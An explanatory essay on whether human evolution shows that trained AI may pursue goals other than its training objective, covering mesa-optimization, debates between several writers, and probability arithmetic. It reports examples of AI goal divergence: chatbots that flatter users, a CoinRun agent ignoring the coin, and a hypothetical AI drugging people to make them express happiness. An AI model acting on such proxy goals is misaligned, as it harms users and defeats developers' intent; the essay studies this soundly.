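# What one case, the evolution of human goals, can show about trained AI

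## The argument from human evolution and three ways to read it

The argument from human evolution compares training an AI to natural selection. Natural selection favoured traits that spread genes, yet people want many things besides spreading their genes, and some of what they do, such as using contraception, works directly against it. Several writers on AI risk infer that a trained AI may likewise end up pursuing something other than what its training rewarded, and that its developers may be unable to correct it if it is sufficiently capable. The people who use this comparison do not all intend the same kind of inference, and how much follows from it depends on the kind.

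### Natural selection and gradient descent

Lecture slides from UC San Diego list what natural selection requires. Members of a population must differ in some trait that offspring inherit, the environment must make some variants more useful than others, and carriers of the useful variants must leave more offspring. Those variants then make up a larger share of the next generation. Fitness in this sense means how likely an organism is to reproduce, and has little to do with health or strength.

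Inclusive genetic fitness also counts the copies of an organism's genes that its relatives pass on. The biologist William Hamilton worked out the idea in 1964. A chick carries half of each parent's genes, and full siblings also share half on average. Suppose a gene leads a young bird to give up one chick of its own and help its parents raise two extra siblings. On average, the gene loses half a copy and gains one, so it tends to spread even though the birds that carry it have fewer chicks.

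None of this involves a purpose, and the slides warn students against sentences that imply one, such as "Humans evolved speech in order to better communicate." When writers on AI speak of evolution's "goal" or "objective", the literal claim is that one criterion, fitness, determines which genetic changes persist. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a forum post hostile to the argument, treats the loose talk of goals as fixable, since the argument can be restated in terms of a criterion.

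AI training has such a criterion by design. A neural network is a large calculation whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. Training feeds the network an input, compares the output with the wanted one, and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. Gradient descent then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. The network becomes useful after billions of these steps. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which replaces the error with a reward for good results.

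Natural selection and gradient descent are both cases of outer optimization, a process that repeatedly changes a system so that it scores better on some criterion (the training objective). The inner goal, by contrast, is what the resulting organism or AI pursues when it chooses between actions.

An optimization process can produce something that has no inner goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap. A designer searched for a shape that keeps water in, but the cap does no searching itself. A program that compares possible plans and picks the one that scores best does have a goal, which may differ from the one its training scored. In the paper's toy example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for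 red things earn the same reward in these mazes. In mazes with blue doors and some red objects, the second agent walks past the door. Such a difference between inner goal and training objective is called divergence.

### The argument step by step

The argument pairs the parts of the human case with the parts of AI training:

| | Human case | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Outer optimization | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
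| What it changes | The genome | The network's weights |
| Training objective | Inclusive genetic fitness | The loss or reward that developers chose |
| Inner goal | Sweet food, sex, love, friendship, curiosity | Whatever the trained AI pursues |
| Later conditions | Contraception, junk food | Use outside training, perhaps with much greater abilities |

With the pairing in place, the argument has four premises.

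1. Natural selection is outer optimization, and inclusive genetic fitness was its training objective when it shaped human beings.
2. Human beings have inner goals other than inclusive genetic fitness.
3. Gradient descent is also outer optimization, with a training objective that developers choose.
4. Gradient descent is like natural selection in whatever respect makes the human outcome informative about AI.

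The conclusion is that a trained AI can, or probably will, or in certain conditions will, have inner goals other than its training objective.

Premise 3 is uncontroversial. Premise 2 is less secure than it looks. One participant in the online dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* counts humanity's enormous population as a success by the standard of fitness. Premise 4 is deliberately vague because the people who use it have different respects in mind, and the verb in the conclusion depends on which one they mean.

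The best-known statement of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting the development of superhuman AI. In 2022 he wrote a long list of reasons to expect such an AI to kill everyone, which is on MIRI's website. In item 16 he argues that training hard on an exact loss function does not make an AI keep pursuing that loss function in new conditions. He cites humans as evidence that, even with a very simple and exact criterion, outer optimization "doesn't produce inner optimization in that direction". He writes that this "is what happened in the only case we know about" and that there are "deep theoretical reasons to expect it to happen again".

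Those reasons concern the order in which a limited search finds solutions. Many possible minds would do well on the training objective, and Yudkowsky expects the first ones found to have some other inner goal. Elsewhere on the list he argues that a false belief leads an organism or AI to make predictions that fail, which creates pressure to correct the belief. There is no such pressure to correct a goal that produces good behaviour in every training situation and bad behaviour only in situations that training never includes. He expects this to hold for both natural selection and gradient descent.

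Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave the argument a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) illustrates it with food. Prehistoric people who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive. Selection favoured people who enjoyed the taste of sugar, rather than creating a desire for calories as such. Much later, people used modern chemistry to make sucralose, which satisfies that taste but contains no energy. In the parallel with AI, developers cannot directly install a wish to be helpful, so they train on outward signs such as users' approval. An AI with more power over its surroundings than it had in training might discover that drugging people is a good way to make them express happiness. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares emphasized that the change in conditions turned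 a small gap between what people pursued and what served their fitness into a large one once they could manufacture Oreos.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, uses squirrels to explain why selection would favour a stand-in like sweetness. Squirrels had to survive winters long before any squirrel brain could connect winter, food and reproduction. A squirrel could in principle store nuts as part of a plan to pass on its genes, but that would take a sophisticated brain, and an urge to bury nuts was far easier for selection to produce. Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent works in a similar way, strengthening whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour immediately. Their example is that training often rewarded chatbots for flattering users, and the chatbots seem to have acquired something like a basic impulse to flatter, which persists even with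 users sliding into psychosis. On this account, AI developers are in a position like natural selection's, and it is misleading to compare them to engineers who design a machine part by part.

Hubinger and colleagues' paper, which gave the field much of its vocabulary, uses the human case more modestly, to illustrate its terms. They call the outer process the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. A trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal is a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below"), and its goal is the mesa-objective, which corresponds to the inner goal here. In their account, plants only carry out heuristics that selection put in place, while human brains search for ways to reach goals. That search lets people do things that are new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers, and also lets them score very badly on fitness by choosing to have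 no children.

In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues write that they "do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny". They offer it as an evocative analogy "and, to some extent, an existence proof". They make their more careful arguments in the rest of the paper, where they examine what features of tasks and training methods would make divergence more or less likely. Their case about machine learning therefore doesn't depend on the comparison with evolution.

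The example has since been used in teaching. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses it to explain why a trained model's objective may differ from the cost function used in training, and introduces it with the words "A famous example is ourselves".

### Can, probably will, will where the cause is present

Yudkowsky combines three claims in a few lines of item 16: divergence has really happened, it happened in the only case on record, and it happened for a reason that should apply again. Each claim can support the argument on its own, and each requires a different degree of similarity between evolution and AI training.

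On the possibility reading, the human case shows that outer optimization can produce goals that diverge from the criterion being optimized. This single counterexample is enough to refute the belief that a system trained hard enough on some criterion must come to want that criterion. Yudkowsky uses the human case this way when he says it is enough to defeat alignment proposals built on that assumption. The argument requires only a slight similarity between natural selection and gradient descent. Both have to fall under the same general belief, but they can differ in speed and in how they make changes. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this reading and holds that nothing much stronger follows from evolution.

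The likelihood reading treats the human case as a sample, of size one, of how often outer optimization produces divergence. It relies on the phrase "the only case we know about", because if the only known case ended in divergence, that is some reason to expect the same of the next. How strong a reason it is depends on probabilities, and three terms are useful for discussing them.

A prior is how probable someone thinks a claim is before an observation, and a posterior is how probable they think it is afterwards. The two are connected by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the rival claim is true. Suppose a colleague walks into a windowless office with a wet umbrella, and the question is whether it is raining. The forecast gave a 20% chance of rain, which is odds of 1 to 4. Colleagues arrive with wet umbrellas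 on 80% of rainy days and 5% of dry ones, perhaps because of a sprinkler by the door, so the likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 5, or 16. Multiplying the prior odds by 16 gives posterior odds of 16 to 4, which is a probability of 80%. If the sprinkler also wet umbrellas on 80% of dry days, the ratio would be 1, and seeing a wet umbrella would not change the probability of rain.

On this reading, the fact that people have goals other than fitness is evidence that outer optimization usually produces divergence, as opposed to the rival claim that it seldom does. The reading needs two assumptions. The first is that evolution and AI training belong to one reference class, the set of cases similar enough to count together when estimating a frequency. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* illustrates the idea with wars. Most wars have had fewer than a million casualties, so one might expect the same of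 the next war, unless there is reason to think that modern wars or this particular war belong in a different group. The second assumption is that the human case is a fair draw from that class. If people noticed it only because it shows divergence, it is weaker evidence about frequency than a case picked without regard to its outcome. Yudkowsky confines the class to processes that produced a general intelligence, which leaves one member, and he urges suspicion of anyone who prefers other data.

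On the mechanism reading, the human case illustrates a cause of divergence that is also present in AI training. MIRI's *The Problem*, a later introduction to the institute's views, explicitly uses the example this way. It says that the human case "illustrates" a general claim about outer optimization, and that deep learning, though much less random than natural selection, shares "the relevant property of finding minimally viable simple solutions first" and building on them step by step. On this reading, divergence should be expected if that property is present and strong enough.

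This reading can hold even if evolution and gradient descent differ in many ways, as long as none of the differences removes the cause they share. Its defenders have to say precisely what that cause is, show that it was at work when selection shaped human desires, and show that it is at work in gradient descent. If they succeed, the evidence about AI comes largely from the facts about gradient descent, and the human case is an example of where such a cause can lead.

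Yudkowsky and Soares rely on differences between evolution and AI training as well as similarities, which makes sense only if particular causes are what matters to them. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also from the book's supplement, they argue that AI training will not reproduce human friendship and honesty. Selection had to fit everything it learned into about three billion DNA bases, roughly 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. That was too little room for a complete guide to when lying is advantageous, and making people care about honesty was a compact alternative. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly and can store enormous numbers of separate conversational patterns, so it has less need for that shortcut. They say the two processes are alike in blindly adjusting inner parameters until the required outward behaviour appears. They therefore expect divergence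 to carry over to AI, but not the kinder results of human evolution.

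## What exactly was observed in the human case

The argument rests on one case, so what it can show depends heavily on how that case's outcome is described. Writers describe it in three ways, often without saying which they mean: people do not have genetic fitness as a goal, people have fewer descendants than they could, and the human species has multiplied enormously. All three can be true at once. Similarly, a salesman on commission might care mainly about chatting with customers, earn less than he would if he thought only of money, and still outsell everyone else in the firm.

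### What people want

Of the three descriptions, the claim about what people want bears most directly on divergence. Soares defends it with two imaginary offers. The first would replace a person's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that serves the same purpose, such as steering the person towards safe places with plenty of food, but by calculation and with more foresight than the inherited feeling. Because a love of art might also attract mates, the offer includes a boost in attractiveness that exactly makes up for the loss. A person whose goal was fitness would accept. Soares says he would refuse, and he suggests that readers who would also refuse consider whether their reason is the number of descendants they would have.

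The second offer is to die now and be replaced by a being, made from the same atoms, that does nothing but spread the dead person's genes. Someone who valued only fitness would consider this close to the best offer imaginable, but most people would find it horrifying.

Soares concludes from this only that people regularly trade fitness against other things they value. He agrees that many people want children and love them. He also concedes that small changes to human psychology are unlikely to raise fitness dramatically, since selection would probably have found any that did. He says that whether an AI with a similarly partial attachment to human values would be dangerous is a separate and more controversial question.

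Specialists would find the limited conclusion unsurprising. Biologists in earlier decades often modelled animals as if they were trying to maximize fitness, usually as a convenient simplification. In the late 1980s Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, rejected this as a description of how people decide. They proposed that minds contain many separate adaptations that respond to things correlated with fitness in ancestral conditions, such as food, mates and kin.

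There are exceptions. Jacob Cannell, who defends evolution's record in the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, points to men who go to great lengths to father children by sperm donation, some of them committing serious crimes to do it. His opponent, TekhneMakre, agrees that such men probably count as pursuing fitness but says there are very few of them.

One common version of the claim is that people may care about passing on some of their traits, but not about genes specifically. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that this confuses two meanings of "gene". The word can mean a unit of heredity, which is whatever makes offspring resemble their parents in some respect, or it can mean a stretch of DNA. If selection favoured making as many copies of the molecule as possible, we would expect animals to fill their cells with spare copies of the genome, which would burden them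 very little. They don't, and human red blood cells even eject their nucleus, DNA included. Selection favours the spread of a trait through offspring, and spare copies within a cell produce no additional offspring with the trait. The post allows for some borderline cases, such as viruses and the stretches of DNA that copy themselves from place to place within a genome.

With this correction, a person's indifference to DNA as a substance is no longer evidence of divergence, because selection did not score the amount of DNA. Soares also asks whether parents would object if their children moved to silicon and no longer had genomes. If those children kept their inherited traits and passed them on, heredity would continue in a different medium, so parents who took the news calmly would not show that they were indifferent to fitness. The correction does not affect the offers about scenery and replacement,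 which do not depend on what genes are made of.

The next step in *The Evolution Argument Sucks* is weaker. Most people want many future people to resemble them in body and mind, and the post concludes from this that they want their genes to spread and are "somewhat" aligned with selection. But nearly all humans share most of the traits people have in mind here, and selection works on differences, making some variants more common than others. Someone who wants humanity to continue and does not mind whose children continue it wants something that fitness doesn't measure. TekhneMakre reports revulsion at the thought of a humanity made up only of copies of TekhneMakre, which is roughly what complete success by the standard of fitness would be.

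### Whether fitness was the objective

The evidence about what people want shows that human goals diverged from the training objective only if that objective was fitness, which is the argument's first premise. Kaj Sotala disputes this premise in the Alignment Forum post *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*. He argues that selection acts on particular traits and that fitness measures how strongly it acts on them.

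He makes the point with a calculation about breeding moths. Suppose wing colour depends on one gene with a light variant and a dark variant, and each moth carries two copies of the gene. Of 100 moths, 36 have two light copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies, which makes 120 light copies and 80 dark ones. A breeder who likes pale moths breeds all 36 of the lightest, 36 of the mixed moths and 8 of the darkest. If each of these passes on 100 copies, the next generation receives 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones. The fitness of the light variant is 5,400 divided by 120, or 45, and that of the dark variant is 2,600 divided by 80, or 32.5. The light variant's share rises from 60% to 67.5%.

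Sotala says it would be odd to describe the breeder as optimizing the moths for fitness. The breeder was selecting for paleness, and the gap between 45 and 32.5 shows how strongly he favoured it. The arithmetic would be the same if birds were eating the dark moths. A theoretical paper on the *concepts of fitness and selection* gives this idea some support. It goes through four major definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that under each of them fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection.

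Sotala adds that the traits selection favours keep changing. Pale peppered moths were the norm in England until soot blackened the cities and dark moths became better hidden from birds. Pale moths came to dominate again once the air was cleaner. Some bacteria produce a toxin together with its antidote. After their susceptible rivals have died out, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection favours bacteria that don't make it. The antidote then becomes a waste too, and once no bacteria have it, the toxin is useful again. Someone training an AI to classify pictures does not reverse the criterion like this.

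If the objective was the traits that evolution selected for, people seem to pursue it fairly faithfully. Selection favoured caring about one's offspring, and most people work hard to keep their children alive. Sotala notes that people still have separate desires for sex, for having children and for looking after them, along with many other motives that sometimes override these. He cites a 2022 study in which 22% of those polled neither had children nor wanted them, so the other 78% had children or wanted them. He takes this as weak evidence that an AI would continue to pursue what its training selected for as it became more capable.

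A commenter called leogao, replying beneath Sotala's post, accepted most of the biology but rejected the conclusion. leogao agreed that calling fitness the objective is "somewhat sloppy shorthand", but argued that the comparison with AI does not need the favoured traits to stay the same. AlphaGo, the Go program that learned partly by playing against versions of itself, might early on have earned rewards for a tactic that beat weak opponents, then stopped earning them once its opponents learned to defend. The tactics that training favours can change while the criterion stays the same. Similarly, selection favours pale or dark wings in wild moths according to which helps them survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction describe the criterion better than any colour does. A breeder chooses the colour first and arranges the breeding to suit it, whereas in the wild the favoured colour depends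 on the surroundings.

leogao also denied that anyone claims people have recently acquired new desires out of nowhere. The claim is only that old drives now have different consequences. On that account the divergence was already there on the savanna, where it did little damage to anyone's fitness.

Sotala replied by separating two claims that he thought his post had run together. He accepted that a drive, once it exists, keeps operating even when its results no longer match the reason it arose, so an AI's behaviour might change in new conditions. But he rejected the idea that human history gives strong reason to expect a change so large that the original goal becomes unrecognizable. He also still thought the analogy partly failed, because AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning and could aim directly at winning from the start, whereas human ancestors acquired a mixture of motives, some only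 distantly connected with having surviving children.

leogao's reply seems right on the narrower question of whether fitness can stand in for the training objective. If the objective is whatever traits selection happened to favour, divergence becomes almost impossible by definition. By the trait standard, chatbots that flatter their users are doing just what training selected them to do, yet their developers wanted helpfulness. The contrast that matters is between the criterion that decides which changes persist and the motives that happened to do well by it. Sotala's account of the motives survives this. Much of what people do today, including playing computer games, plausibly comes from old desires in new surroundings, and anyone who uses the human case to suggest that wholly new goals appear as intelligence grows is misdescribing it.

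After debating Cannell, TekhneMakre wanted different vocabulary. Evolution does not plan ahead or care how the future goes, so it has no goals for people to be misaligned with. A process can still select very hard for one thing and produce a planner that tries to achieve another, and TekhneMakre proposed calling this relation "selection-misaligned".

### Fewer descendants than people could have

Birth rates are the most visible evidence that people do not maximize fitness. The usual measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children an average woman would have over her life at current birth rates. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts it at 2.25 for the world, down from 3.31 in 1990. The replacement rate, which keeps a population steady in the long run, is about 2.1 in a rich country. It is about 2.2 worldwide because more children die young in poorer places.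 According to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, an August 2026 study by Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick finds that the world has probably already dropped below the worldwide replacement rate. The UN's central projection puts that drop about two decades from now.

South Korea's fertility rate is far below replacement level. It was 0.8 in 2025, according to *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (The Korea Times, 2026). If that rate held, each generation would be a little under 40% of the size of the one before. The rate rose to 0.9 in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September* (The Korea Times, 2026). The country's statistics ministry attributes the rise to more marriages, more people in their thirties and more positive attitudes to having children.

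Showing that people have fewer descendants than they could requires comparing how many they have with how many they would have if they tried, so a low birth rate is not enough by itself. TekhneMakre offers two observations as evidence that people could have more: very few men show much interest in donating sperm, and very many couples who could raise a child take care not to conceive one. Cannell considers the comparison irrelevant, because in many species only a small fraction of individuals reproduce at all, and the reason a given individual fails to makes no difference to selection. TekhneMakre answers that the reason does matter if the question is what the individual was trying to do. Unlike an early death, years of deliberate contraception are good evidence about a person's goals.

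Yudkowsky describes contraception as part of a sudden burst of technology that broke the link between human desires and fitness. Sotala argues that people have always limited their families. He quotes *The Anthropology of Childhood*, which reports that the Ache, a foraging people in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, and that 54 of 141 births recorded among the Ayoreo of Bolivia during one period of fieldwork ended in infanticide. Foragers had small families because they had to carry small children from place to place, while farmers had large ones because children could work. Sotala takes up the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that growing wealth is returning people to something like forager habits. Low fertility would then result from people weighing children against other things as their ancestors did, but in new circumstances.

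Some of that restraint may have served fitness, since a mother on the move who can carry only one small child might raise more children to adulthood by giving birth to fewer. South Korea's birth rate is much harder to explain this way, because nearly every child born there survives. So Sotala's history undermines the claim that contraception caused a sudden break, but it doesn't show that modern families are anywhere near the size that would maximize descendants.

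*The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that nobody knows how well humanity would have done with a stronger urge to reproduce. People with that urge might have put less effort into keeping a community going or understanding their surroundings, and its author suggests in the comments that strengthening the urge in the distant past might have left fewer people alive in 2026. A commenter replied that this is impossible to test, whereas present births are easy to count and are far better than chance and far below the optimum. Both points can be accepted, because the speculation is about which desires were best for the species over many thousands of years, while a rich couple today who wanted as many descendants as possible could plainly have more than one or two.

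It is unclear whether the shortfall will last. One commenter on Cannell's post expected selection to correct it, because the people who most want children leave the most descendants. Another replied that culture is changing faster than genes can respond. Births in South Korea have risen year on year for 27 consecutive months, far too fast for genetic change to be the cause, which gives the second commenter some support. A national birth rate depends on housing, marriage and the age of the population as well as on what people want, so it is a poor measure of how far human goals are from fitness.

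### The growth of the species

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell interprets the same history very differently. He measures evolutionary success by something like the number of copies of the genes that define a species. If a typical great ape species scores 1, he puts humans at more than 10,000. The world had 8.2 billion people in 2024, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024). Counting individuals, Cannell's ratio therefore holds as long as a typical great ape species has fewer than about 820,000 members, and no living species of chimpanzee, gorilla or orangutan comes near that number.

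Cannell accuses Soares of criticizing a detail of the design while ignoring how well it performed. He argues that a human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, would perform terribly if it tried to work out the effect of every meal or friendship on its genes, so a bundle of indirect desires was the better design. He adds that if intelligence commonly led species to lose interest in reproducing, one would expect to find traces of earlier technological species that died out that way, such as intelligent dinosaurs or city-building early relatives of elephants. Nobody has found any. He allows that this evidence is open to a selection effect, since people could only be here to look if their own lineage had not failed.

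TekhneMakre's main objection is that selection within a species favours genes that become more common relative to the alternatives, rather than a large total. If every human family doubled, the population would double, but no gene would have become more common relative to any other. A gene can even spread while it harms the species. Suppose its carriers have slightly more offspring than others, but every copy slightly reduces everyone's offspring. The gene will still spread to the whole population, which may then shrink or die out. Sotala gives a real-world example from a textbook. Bushes that evolve trunks shade their neighbours and take their water and nutrients, so trees replace bushes. Once there are only trees, they shade each other, and all produce less fruit than the bushes did.

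Another commenter on Cannell's post thinks the relative measure can't be right, because a gene that cut a population from a million to ten would get a perfect score if all ten carried it. Cannell points out that species compete with one another, and that his argument needs only some reasonable measure on which humanity has not failed. TekhneMakre responds that competition between species contributed very little to the design of human beings compared with competition between genes within the human lineage. If we could pick an extreme outcome afterwards and say the process had been searching for it, every search would count as a success.

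They also disagree about the future. TekhneMakre sees population growth as a temporary by-product of the power people gained from technology they developed for their own reasons. Cannell replies that calling the growth temporary assumes the conclusion, and that only history counts as evidence. Demographers do expect the growth to end. The UN projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick project one of about 9 billion around 2056, with a fall afterwards. By Cannell's measure, the fall would hardly matter for a long time, because a human population of one billion would still be over a thousand times larger than an ape species of 820,000.

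Cannell's population count measures what human activity has led to so far, and that result could have been the same whether people were pursuing fitness, comfort or knowledge. Even if we accept his measure, people's goals still differ from it, as he partly concedes when he calls the brain's goals a complicated stand-in for fitness. His argument is therefore more useful for judging how harmful divergence in an AI would be than for judging whether it occurs.

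| Description of the outcome | Does it count as divergence? | Which reading it can serve |
|---|---|---|
| People do not represent genetic fitness as a goal | Yes, if fitness is the training objective. Largely no if the objective is the particular traits that selection favoured, as Sotala proposes | The possibility reading directly. The mechanism reading, given an account of why selection produced other goals. The likelihood reading, if other cases are also judged by what the resulting system pursues |
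| People have fewer descendants than they could | Not by itself, since bad luck or poverty can have the same effect. Deliberate avoidance of children by people who could raise them is good evidence of it | The possibility reading, as supporting evidence. The mechanism reading, where old desires have new results. The likelihood reading only weakly, because birth rates do not measure the size of the difference in goals |
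| The species multiplied enormously | No. It is a result, and is compatible with goals quite unlike fitness | None as support. Cannell uses it against the likelihood reading, to argue that the one known case was a success |

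## The case as proof that divergence is possible

An existence proof shows that something can happen by giving one example of it, but one example doesn't show how often it happens. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, then fails at n = 40, where it equals 1,681, or 41 × 41. The formula n² + n + 2 gives a prime, 2, at n = 0 and never again, because all its later values are even numbers greater than 2. A single failure proves that a formula doesn't always give primes, but someone who knows only that it failed once can't tell which of these two it resembles.

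If fitness was the training objective for humans and people pursue other things, then optimizing for an objective does not always produce a system that has it as a goal. This holds whether such mismatches are rare or happen nearly every time.

### The belief that the case refutes

Zack Davis's 2024 dialogue *The Standard Analogy* uses the term "naïve mirroring expectation" for the belief that when outer optimization rewards something and produces a system with goals, the system will pursue that reward. The dialogue's pessimist, Doomimir, says he has disproved this belief by citing human evolution. Its optimist, Simplicia, agrees at once, saying that it sounds like a really dumb idea and that she hopes he can talk people out of it, if he ever meets any who believe it.

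Doomimir thinks Simplicia holds the expectation she has just disowned, without noticing. She allows a safety plan to include the step "We train for X and get X", and he can't see what else would justify that step. Simplicia answers that it depends on what X is and how the training works. Someone who presses a reward button whenever an AI behaves well may end up with an AI that values button presses, or something else that happened to accompany them. But she thinks people can learn to predict which goals a particular setup will produce, and choose the setup accordingly.

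Her favourite example is a network that researchers trained to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. When they examined its internal workings, they found that it had learned a real algorithm for the task. Doomimir accepts that training can shape behaviour in this sense, but insists that the result is specific to one set of training examples, one set of test conditions and one method of search, and that it doesn't generalize to what an AI will want.

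The human case therefore shows that a developer can't conclude "the AI wants X" just from "we rewarded X", which is one argument for Simplicia's step. The developer may still reach that conclusion from detailed knowledge of the network, the data and the training method, and the human case doesn't show that such an argument must fail.

Alex Turner makes the same logical point in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Some people argue that reinforcement learning will produce agents that want reward because it selects agents that collect a lot of it. Turner replies that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that evolution, which selected for inclusive genetic fitness, produced creatures that optimize for it. He allows that reinforcement learning might still produce reward-seekers, but says the fact of selection is not enough to show that it will.

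Turner uses the human case to argue against a disaster scenario that has long worried writers on AI risk, in which an AI trained with a reward button seizes the button. He imagines a robot whose trainer presses the button each time it puts trash in a can. The reward strengthens whatever processing led the robot to do this, and that processing was probably about trash, not the button. On his account, the robot comes to care about tidying up, a goal that differs from its reward and is much safer. The mere possibility that goals diverge from reward therefore supports optimism about AI as much as pessimism.

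### Whether anyone believes it

Turner thinks that much of his own field expects trained agents to want reward. He quotes a standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, which describes the subject as learning how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". He also reports that he did a PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning and still believed that trained agents pursue reward. His quotations are ambiguous, though. They may describe what the learning procedure searches for, which is reasonable, or what the finished agent wants, which is the naïve expectation. A biologist who describes natural selection as maximizing fitness is not claiming that rabbits think about fitness. Such descriptions make it easy to slide into the claim that trained agents always want reward, but they are weak evidence that researchers would defend that claim if asked.

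Some reinforcement learning theorems guarantee the best possible behaviour under certain conditions. Turner points out that real training doesn't meet those conditions. For example, they require an AI to try every available action at least once, and an AI that did this would quickly destroy itself. Natural selection didn't meet the conditions either, so the human case is not a counterexample to the theorems. In general, the human case can't refute a universal claim that is restricted to conditions evolution never met.

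*IABIED Book Review* (2026) retells a parable from Yudkowsky and Soares's book in which two aliens try to predict what humans will want. One reasons that selection favours fitness, so humans will eat only what nourishes them and have sex only to produce offspring. The other correctly expects a variety of drives that merely tended to go along with fitness. The parable is a good argument against expecting a perfect match between what selection favours and what humans want. The review also quotes the book's forecast that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Showing that a match isn't guaranteed gives no support to the claim that one is extremely unlikely, so that forecast has to rest on the book's other arguments.

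Human beings are a clear counterexample to a related and probably more common belief, that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out what its training was for and adopt that as its goal. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, concede that the opposite can seem incoherent, asking how a superintelligent machine could understand that making paperclips is trivial and go on making them. But biologists have understood inclusive genetic fitness since the 1960s, and understanding it did not make them want it. The human case is hardest to replace on this point because few other products of outer optimization can understand the criterion that shaped them.

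### From natural selection to neural networks

Even if some outer optimization produces divergence, it doesn't follow that gradient descent on neural networks can, just as it doesn't follow from some mammals laying eggs that dogs can. The step from evolution to AI still needs a weak form of the argument's fourth premise: nothing about gradient descent rules out what happened under natural selection.

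*The Evolution Argument Sucks* gives a possible reason to reject that premise. Selection shapes a genome, and the adult then develops from it in whatever surroundings it meets. It may be impossible for DNA to reliably encode a desire for something as abstract as fitness. AI training adjusts the finished network directly, so it may not face that limit, in which case selection's failure would be very weak evidence about AI training. Simplicia gives a different reason. Selection's only feedback is which variants spread, whereas developers can correct an AI's output in as much detail as they like, across billions of examples.

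Either point could make divergence rarer in AI than in evolution, but neither is nearly enough to rule it out. There is also direct evidence that divergence happens in neural networks, and this evidence doesn't depend on any likeness to evolution. The book review describes a 2022 experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game. Researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end and rarely picked it up.

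The human case is no longer needed to show that gradient descent can produce divergence. It still matters for claims about general intelligence, because the CoinRun agent did not understand what its training was for. Someone could believe that mismatches happen only in simple systems and disappear once an AI is clever enough. Unlike CoinRun, the human case is relevant to that view, but using it again requires the premise that evolution and AI training are alike.

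### What the refutation does to an estimate

Suppose a reader gives a 10% probability to the claim that training always yields matching goals, and a 30% probability to divergence if that claim is false. The reader's overall probability of divergence is then 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%. If the reader accepts the human case as a refutation of the claim, that probability rises to 30%.

In general, if u is the probability of the universal claim and p is the chance of divergence when the claim is false, the estimate goes from (1 − u) × p to p. The rise is u × p. With p fixed at 30%, the size of the change depends entirely on how strongly the reader believed the universal claim beforehand:

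| Belief in "always matches" | Estimate before | Estimate after | Rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 1% | 29.7% | 30% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 27% | 30% | 3 |
| 50% | 15% | 30% | 15 |
| 90% | 3% | 30% | 27 |

Simplicia is in the top row. She never believed the universal claim, so the human case doesn't refute anything she thought. Doomimir is frustrated with her partly because he expects a refutation to change the mind of someone who already agreed with it. Most people who have thought about AI risk are probably near the top of the table too. They also knew about contraception long before they met the argument, so their starting estimate, whether 30% or some other figure, may already reflect the human case.

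The full three-point rise also assumes that the reader's 10% rested on a belief about outer optimization in general. If 4 of those 10 points instead came from a belief that gradient descent in particular always transmits its objective, the human case removes only the other 6. Of the remaining 94 points, 90 are on the view that divergence sometimes happens, so the estimate is 90/94 × 0.3, or about 28.7%.

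These calculations use the human case only as a refutation and keep p at 30%. An existence proof can't settle whether one observed divergence should also raise p, because that is a question about how often divergence happens.

Even a post as hostile as *The Evolution Argument Sucks* can accept that the case proves divergence is possible. The post concedes only that the resulting goals need not be to fulfil the criterion optimally, and a slight difference in goals would be enough for that. It also objects to keeping the comparison only as a teaching aid, arguing that if it isn't accurate enough to prove a strong conclusion, it gives learners a false sense of understanding how AI works. Using the case only as an existence proof avoids this objection, because it teaches only that a match is not automatic.

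A pessimist needs to show much more than the absence of a guarantee, because training without one might fail only once in ten thousand attempts or nearly every time. Simplicia complains that Doomimir allows only two possibilities: an AI adopts its training objective exactly, which kills everyone, or nobody can tell what it will do, which also kills everyone. She suspects that the correct theory is more detailed. The human case doesn't prove her right, but it also doesn't show that training is likely to fail.

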